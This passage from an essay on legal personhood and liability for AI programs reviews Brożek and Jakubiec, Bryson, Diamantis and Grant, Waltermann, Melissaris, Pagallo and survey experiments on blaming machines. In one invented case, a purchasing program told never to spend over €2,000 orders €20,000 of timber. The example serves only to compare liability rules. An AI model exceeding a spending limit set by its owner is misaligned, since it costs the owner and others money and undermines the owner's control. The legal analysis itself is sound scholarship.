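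It also leaves the program responsible for nothing, because the contract binds the owner. The program is an agent in the sense of agency law but not a legal agent in Brożek and Jakubiec's sense. One could therefore accept their whole argument and still let programs make contracts this way. More recent writers have kept this approach now that AI systems can carry out long tasks by themselves. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify the problems such systems create. *The Phantom Agent* proposes treating these systems as "non-personal agents" and attributing their conduct to identifiable human principals.

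In their 2004 paper, Chopra and White thought that the problem of contracts did not justify personhood. Other solutions were adequate, a program might own nothing, and if many copies of a program worked together, it would be hard to say who the person was. The only advantage they saw, which they considered minor, was that a customer could sue the program itself for exceeding its authority.

Chopra and White were more open to personhood in the future. They expected a legislature to consider how well programs performed mental tasks, whether they could hold money and remain solvent, whether they changed their behaviour when threatened with punishment, and the advantages and disadvantages of granting personhood. None of these was a strict requirement, since a company is a legal person even though it cannot do anything without human beings. Their 2011 book distinguishes independent legal personality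 from dependent legal personality, in which someone else has to act for the person, as a parent does for a child. In a conference abstract on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Chopra suggested that dependent personality might be possible under existing law.

The publisher presents the book as an argument for personhood, but Chopra, in *The Law of Artificial Agents*, describes the book's aim more cautiously as a theory of legal agency "with or without legal personality". In *Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)*, Chopra (2013) wrote that programs might become legal persons for reasons of expedience, but would become responsible only later, once they had more sophisticated capacities and people had come to accept them, as adults slowly come to accept children as responsible. Brożek and Jakubiec also thought that machines might become responsible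 once people saw them differently. The two accounts differ mostly on how much the law can usefully do before then.

### Bryson, Diamantis and Grant on rights without remedies

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant responded to the Parliament's proposal. They accepted that a legal system could make a robot a person, but argued that it should not.

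They regard legal personality as a fiction, meaning that a legal system can treat something as a person when this serves the system's purposes, whatever that thing is like. They also point out that personality is divisible. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person mainly so that nobody could own it, while American companies have most constitutional rights but no right against self-incrimination in criminal trials. A law that called robots "electronic persons" would therefore settle very little unless it also listed their rights and duties.

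Even then, the rights might be worthless in practice. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to respect, which has some effect because anyone in the country can sue on nature's behalf. In 2011, a group of Ecuadorians used this right to stop a provincial government from widening a road that was damaging a watershed. The United Nations is a less encouraging example. The International Court of Justice advised in the 1940s that the UN could bring claims against states, but it took another half-century to establish that the UN was responsible for its own breaches. In 2017 there was still no reliable procedure for suing an international organisation.

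Bryson, Diamantis and Grant take their main warning from the International Tin Council, through which a group of states had tried to corner the world tin market. The Council ran up debts and became insolvent when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors could not sue it in an English court and tried to recover the debts from the member states instead. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found no rule that made the states liable for contracts made by the Council, which was a separate legal person.

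Courts rarely look behind a legal person to the people who benefit from it. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared that unscrupulous people would therefore use robots as liability shields, giving risky work to a robot that was legally separate from them and had no assets. A robot could be even worse than the Tin Council, because there might be no human being directing it after its creation. The law could require its maker to put money into an account for it, but the money could run out, and a court could not imprison the robot instead.

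The Tin Council case shows how dangerous a new legal person can be when no one else is legally liable for its debts. A legislature that created electronic persons could avoid this danger by making owners pay whatever their robots could not, or by requiring insurance. But the robot's legal personality would then be little more than a formality, much as the Commission's expert group argued.

Brożek and Jakubiec describe Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, along with Hage, as permissivists who would limit legal personhood only because of its consequences. This is partly fair to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, who wrote that nothing in the nature of legal systems prevents robots from becoming persons, and whose main objections concern the people who would be harmed. But they also considered whether robots might have moral rights that the law ought to recognise, and concluded that there was no moral obligation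 to make them persons.

The contrast with Brożek and Jakubiec's own position is also weaker than they suggest. They treat the need for people to understand a law as a limit that comes from the concept of responsibility, and the dangers of abuse as external to that concept. But they require understanding because the law would not otherwise work in practice. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also explain why a law might exist only in books, but they blame missing procedures and money. If people's failure to understand a law limits what a legislature can achieve, so does a victim's inability to sue or to collect what a court awards her.

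### An unauthorised order for €20,000

An invented case shows how much the choice between these positions matters. A furniture maker uses a program to buy timber and instructs it never to spend more than €2,000 on one order. The program orders €20,000 worth of oak, which the seller cuts to the furniture maker's measurements and delivers. Nobody else can use the boards, and the furniture maker refuses to pay.

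If the program is a mere tool, he owes the full €20,000, as if he had typed the wrong number himself. He may be able to recover the money from the company that designed the software.

Under agency law, the program had no actual authority to place the order, so the outcome depends on its apparent authority. If the furniture maker had until recently paid for orders of this size without complaint, the seller had good reason to think the program could place another one, and he owes her €20,000. If all his earlier orders were small and she did not check, he probably owes her nothing. She cannot sue the program either, because it is not a person, so she loses €20,000 unless she has a claim against the software company.

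Now suppose the program is an electronic person with a fund of €5,000 and no insurance. If it still buys on the furniture maker's behalf, he remains liable whenever it has apparent authority. When it does not, the seller can sue the program for exceeding its authority and recover €5,000 rather than nothing. If the law instead let the program buy in its own name, the furniture maker would not be a party to the contract. The seller would then recover €5,000 and lose €15,000, even if the furniture maker had paid for large orders before.

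The table gives the seller's loss in each situation, leaving aside legal costs and any claim against the software company.

| Status of the program | Owner had paid for similar orders | Owner had paid only for small orders |
|---|---|---|
| Mere tool | €0 | €0 |
| Agent, but not a person | €0 | €20,000 |
| Agent and electronic person | €0 | €15,000 |
| Electronic person buying in its own name | €15,000 | €15,000 |

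Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's fear is therefore justified if the electronic person replaces the owner as the buyer, but not if it is liable alongside him. Solum would have the program insured. A policy covering the full €20,000 would leave the seller with no loss in either case.

Brożek and Jakubiec would presumably expect the seller to see the furniture maker as the real buyer and to find it absurd to hold a program responsible. She may well feel that way, but if a court has ruled that he owes her nothing, she has good reason to claim the €5,000 from the program's fund. She can do so without believing that the program has free will or deserves blame.

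## Replies to the argument since 2017

Brożek and Jakubiec's article has drawn much less attention than the one by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant in the same special issue. In mid-2026, Crossref, a registry that tracks citations between scholarly works, listed 32 citations for Brożek and Jakubiec's article and 243 for the other. Such a count includes works that only list the article in a bibliography or borrow its labels, restrictivism and permissivism.

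At least three works respond to Brożek and Jakubiec's argument. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, accepts it as the right kind of argument but doubts its prediction. Melissaris (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, criminal acts, criminal responsibility*, calls it "broadly right" and reworks it for criminal law. Lenaerts and Waltermann (2024), in *Folk Concepts and the Effective Regulation of New Technologies*, reject it. These replies come from a small group of scholars. Waltermann and Hage both work at Maastricht, and Waltermann thanks Hage for his comments on the 2021 paper.

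### Waltermann on real agents and shared liability

Waltermann mainly opposes the view that the law should hold only "real" agents responsible, meaning beings that act consciously, freely and intentionally. She argues that humans fit this description less well than they think. In a 2005 experiment, participants compared a man and a woman for the job of police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated. They preferred the man whichever quality he had, and believed that quality was their reason. In another, researchers used magnetic brain stimulation to make people move a particular finger, and the people reported that they had chosen it themselves.

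These findings do little to weaken the argument of Brożek and Jakubiec, who had already rejected restrictivism and accepted that unconscious processes produce many human judgments. Waltermann holds that people's intuitions cannot show what an agent really is, but that they are relevant evidence of how people would react to a law.

She writes that whether a law on responsible machines would fail is an empirical question that nobody has answered. In a footnote she adds that she expects the opposite of what Brożek and Jakubiec predict, partly because people are quick to see intentions in things and partly because the law influences how people see the world. Both sides are guessing, and both present their view as a belief.

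Waltermann also answers the worry that humans would use liable machines to avoid liability themselves. The law already allows a victim to sue several people for the same injury. Under the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of non-binding model rules, she can often claim the full amount from any one of them, though never more than her total loss. Suppose the factory robot causes the passer-by €50,000 in losses through injury and has a fund of €5,000. If the robot and the factory are jointly liable, she can claim all €50,000 from the factory, or take €5,000 from the fund and €45,000 from the factory.

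The robot's liability cannot leave the injured person worse off under this rule, but it hardly helps her unless the factory is bankrupt. The rule also requires some ground for holding the factory liable, and in a responsibility gap there is none. A legislature would first have to create one, for instance by making the factory strictly liable.

### Melissaris on machines without imagination

Melissaris develops Brożek and Jakubiec's argument within criminal law. He argues that a machine cannot perform even the outward act of a crime (the *actus reus*), whereas some writers assume that it can and that it lacks only a guilty mind. If a man's arm jerks in a spasm and hits someone, criminal law does not count the movement as an act, because he did not will it. At least some crimes also require what Melissaris calls imagination, the ability to place one's act in a wider context. A fraudster who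 makes a false statement has to grasp that there is somebody to mislead and that the facts could be described differently.

In Melissaris's example, a technical fault makes a borrower called Betty look unemployed, so a mortgage lender's computer predicts that she will soon default. An analyst called Adam emails the prediction to his manager. Adam can understand that the prediction concerns a real woman and might be wrong. According to Melissaris, the computer does not know that Betty exists or that anyone will read the result, and it has to treat all its data as true.

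This is convincing for a program that scores loans, but less so for a language model, which can point out that two documents contradict each other or reword a message that the reader might misunderstand. Such a model does not treat everything it receives as true, though philosophers can dispute whether these abilities amount to imagination.

Melissaris also argues that the law must be intelligible to the kind of being it binds. Brożek and Jakubiec were thinking of the public, which left them open to the objection about tax law. Melissaris's test is to imagine a world in which everyone is like the defendant. If everyone were a machine without imagination, nobody could understand the law, so on this test the law cannot bind such a machine in our world either.

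The argument avoids the problem of tax law, but it seems to exclude companies too. A company has no imagination apart from that of the people in it, so in a world containing only companies, nothing would understand any law. Yet English courts, which apply the fraud statute Melissaris discusses, do convict companies. Melissaris could reply, as Brożek and Jakubiec did, that there are always people behind a company, but the test would then no longer depend only on what the defendant is like.

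Melissaris concludes that there is no responsibility gap. If a machine never acts, it cannot come between the programmer or user and the harm, so responsibility returns to them. But Melissaris accepts that their liability still depends on how remote the harm was and how grave the risk was. A court might therefore acquit a programmer who could not have foreseen a death, and denying that this is a gap would not help the victim's family.

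### The efficacy argument and its historical test

Lenaerts and Waltermann restate Brożek and Jakubiec's reasoning in a general form, which they call the efficacy argument:

1. If a law departs too far from the general public's view of the world, it will not work.
2. The proposed law departs too far from that view.
3. The proposed law will therefore not work, and so legislators should not adopt it.

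Lenaerts and Waltermann find the same reasoning in debates about punishment, where some scholars argue that societies will never give it up because the urge to punish serious wrongs is too deeply ingrained. The last step of the argument goes further than Brożek and Jakubiec, who did not tell legislators what to do. It also relies on the unstated assumption that a law that will not work is not worth passing, which Lenaerts and Waltermann consider defensible.

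They criticize the first premise. They accept that legal and everyday concepts often coincide, and cite a review that found considerable overlap for intent, knowledge, consent, reasonableness and causation. But they use legal history to argue that legal and everyday concepts influence each other.

Their first case is that of Erik Charell, a Jewish film director. In February 1933 the German studio Ufa hired him to film a novel about the return of Ulysses and paid him 26,000 Reichsmarks in advance. About a month after the payment, Ufa cancelled the contract under a clause that covered "illness, death or a similar reason" and demanded its money back. Every court decided for Ufa. In 1936 the German Supreme Court held that legal personality no longer belonged to every human being and depended on "German or kindred blood", so being Jewish counted as a reason similar to death under the clause.

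The second case is civil death. Early Germanic tribes could declare a traitor an outlaw. His wife became a widow and his children orphans, and anyone could kill him as if he were a wolf. The French Civil Code of 1804 revived the idea as a punishment. A civilly dead person lost his property, and his marriage ended. France abolished civil death in 1854.

The other two cases are Dutch. Until 1957 a married woman needed her husband's permission for any legal transaction beyond ordinary household spending, but wives made such transactions without it all the time, and others always accepted them as valid. Dutch law also prohibited divorce by mutual consent until 1971, but the Supreme Court had ruled in 1883 that a confession of adultery, or a failure to contest the accusation, was sufficient proof. Couples who wanted to separate agreed that one of them would confess, a practice that became known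 as the Big Lie.

Lenaerts and Waltermann go too far in saying that these examples have "falsified" the first premise, and the claim is hard to reconcile with their statement that the question is empirical and that they will not settle it. The Dutch cases support Brożek and Jakubiec. In both, a statute did not fit how people lived, people ignored or evaded it, and the legislature eventually changed the law. Lenaerts and Waltermann include these cases as examples of everyday life changing the law, but we would also expect such changes if the first premise were true.

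The Nazi case is harder to interpret. Lenaerts and Waltermann acknowledge that historians still disagree about how far Germans supported the regime and how far it coerced them. It is also unclear that the law changed what people believed, since prejudice and propaganda were evidently influencing them already. Many registrars refused to marry Jews to non-Jews before September 1935, when a statute first prohibited such marriages. In 1934 the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, said that officials should respect the existing law, and the Supreme Court agreed, but the registrars kept refusing and lower courts supported them.

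Still, Charell's case is awkward for Brożek and Jakubiec, for a reason that Lenaerts and Waltermann mention only in a footnote. If Charell had no legal capacity, he could hardly have been a party to the lawsuit or owed Ufa anything. The judgment made little sense even on its own terms, yet three years of litigation ended in an order to pay. So courts can evidently enforce a doctrine that nobody could explain coherently, at least under a dictatorship.

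Civil death is the best of the four counterexamples, because it required people to treat a living man as dead. It probably did not change anyone's idea of death, since his neighbours could see that he was alive and still understand that his wife could remarry. If it did not, civil death shows that people can follow a rule that contradicts what they believe, which damages the first premise more directly than changing their beliefs would.

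A remaining difficulty is that all four cases concern human beings. Nobody doubted that Charell could direct a film or that a Dutch wife could decide to buy a house. The Germanic tribes outlawed a traitor because they thought he was responsible for his treason. The law took away or withheld these people's rights, but everyone still saw them as responsible for their actions. Brożek and Jakubiec's claim is about whether people can see machines that way. Lenaerts and Waltermann note that liability and personhood are different concepts but treat their argument as covering both, although their evidence is almost entirely about personhood.

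Brożek and Jakubiec also accepted that everyday concepts can change, so the dispute is about whether those concepts must change before the law does. They expected the concepts to change first, and did not consider whether a law could speed this up. Lenaerts and Waltermann are right to raise this possibility. People now say without hesitation that a bank has cheated them, and centuries of company law may have contributed to this.

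Lenaerts and Waltermann do not treat this as a reason to pass such a law. If a statute can change how people see machines, legislators have to ask whether the change would be good, and the Nazi case shows how bad such changes can be. They add that social psychology can also support the same conclusion about concepts, and they refer to *Can Artificial Intelligences Be Moral Agents?*, a 2019 article by Brożek and Bartosz Janik, for a discussion of such arguments.

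### Experiments on blaming machines

The second premise, that the idea of responsible machines is too far from what people believe, is easier to test than the first. Waltermann supports her expectation with a study by Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*. They showed people photographs of a humanoid robot in everyday scenes and asked whether a mechanical or a mental explanation fitted its behaviour better. People leaned towards mechanical explanations but also chose a substantial number of mental ones.

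In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer asked 513 people about an agent (a human, a group or a robot) that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants blamed all three to a roughly similar degree, and were about as willing to call the robot reckless as the human or the group. They could also say that the robot "knew" about the risk only in a metaphorical sense, but were generally unwilling to do so. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it did not.

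This result is hard to reconcile with Brożek and Jakubiec's view that people would blame an android no more than they would a falling stone, since the participants knew from the start that they were judging a robot. The result also counts against Melissaris's assertion that people do not in fact attribute a will to machines.

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima, Cha and colleagues asked 3,559 people about legal responsibility across two studies. Participants wanted to punish machines that had done wrong, even though they did not think the machines had mental states. They also doubted that punishing machines would deter wrongdoing or give wrongdoers what they deserve, and they were unwilling to let machines own assets.

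These answers do not fully support either side. Brożek and Jakubiec assumed that people could not accept a machine's responsibility without seeing it as a genuine agent, yet these participants wanted to punish something they regarded as mindless. But a public that thinks such punishment is pointless, and does not want robots to have money, is unlikely to welcome electronic persons. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor similarly report in *AI as Legal Persons* that most people surveyed opposed giving AI the same legal protection as humans or companies, though liberals, in the American sense, were more favourable than conservatives.

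All three experiments asked for opinions about imaginary or pictured robots, and respondents had nothing at stake in their answers. None measured whether people would bring a claim against a machine or obey a court that upheld one. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. Lenaerts and Waltermann cite reactions to ChatGPT as a sign of how readily people treat a machine as a being with intentions.

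### Accountability without personhood

Other scholars have written about public acceptance of liable machines without discussing Brożek and Jakubiec. One of them, Pagallo (2018), offers a way round their argument in *Apples, oranges, robots*. He separates legal persons from what he calls accountable agents, which can create rights and obligations in civil law without being persons. One precedent is the Roman slave, who could trade with a *peculium*, money or property that his master had set aside for him. This protected the master from ruin and gave the slave's trading partners something to claim. Another is the European Union, which existed for almost two decades before it acquired legal personality.

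Pagallo suggests that a fleet of shared self-driving cars could have a digital *peculium*, much as Italy has a public fund for victims of road accidents. An injured pedestrian would need to know only that the fund pays, not whether the car has free will. But it is doubtful that the car would then be responsible for anything. If its owner has to fill the fund and the car's "liability" means only that victims are paid from it, the arrangement is a form of insurance, and Brożek and Jakubiec need not object to it. The Roman precedent also has the same weakness as Lenaerts and Waltermann's cases, because the slaves who managed a *peculium* were human beings.

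Like Waltermann, Pagallo considers it an empirical question whether accountable machines would work, and he points to a way to investigate it. Since 2003, Japan has set up special zones where scientists and ordinary people try out robots under relaxed rules. They can observe whether the robots do their tasks in ways people find acceptable, and study who should be liable when something goes wrong.

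Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, recommends leaving full personhood aside for the medium term. He compares Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the humanoid robot Sophia in October 2017 with Caligula's plan to make his horse a senator. Novelli and colleagues call the grant largely symbolic, since it had no concrete consequences for anyone's rights. Nobody had specified what Sophia could claim or owe, so a court had nothing to enforce. The grant therefore looks like law that exists only in books, but it does not show that the public's concepts kept it from taking effect.

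Novelli and colleagues do not cite Brożek and Jakubiec either, but their view is similar. They hold that the law often extends personhood to new entities through analogies that fit a community's shared beliefs and values. To show how such analogies can mislead, they use a story from 1908 in which ancient philosophers wake up in the modern world and see a streetcar. One of them reasons that a cart needs a horse, so an invisible or fictitious horse must be pulling it. Lawyers who compare AI with a company, a child or an animal may be making the same mistake, and there is no agreed criterion for choosing the right comparison. Even rationality is of little help, because many programs are rational if it means simple planning, but perhaps none are if it means something more demanding.

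They expect that, without legislation, courts would recognise AI systems as persons only after the systems had performed social roles for a long time, as companies did. This resembles Brożek and Jakubiec's view that practice changes before the law does. But the evidence they cite suggests that a statute could reverse the order. In a study of American decisions on the personhood of artificial entities, courts relied most on whether a statute provided for personhood (45%), followed by the right to sue and be sued (15%). If an American legislature made machines liable, judges might well apply the statute without asking whether the public could see a machine as an author of its actions. However, most of the entities in those cases had people behind them.

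The law could also diverge from public opinion by withholding personhood. Novelli and colleagues cite a 1978 article in which Dennis Tuchler warned that refusing legal personhood to beings that seemed human might offend people's moral intuitions and lead to cynicism or disobedience. Tuchler started from much the same premise as Brożek and Jakubiec, that a law too far from what people believe will lose its influence over them. If people come to regard machines as agents, that premise will count against the American statutes that rule out personhood for AI.
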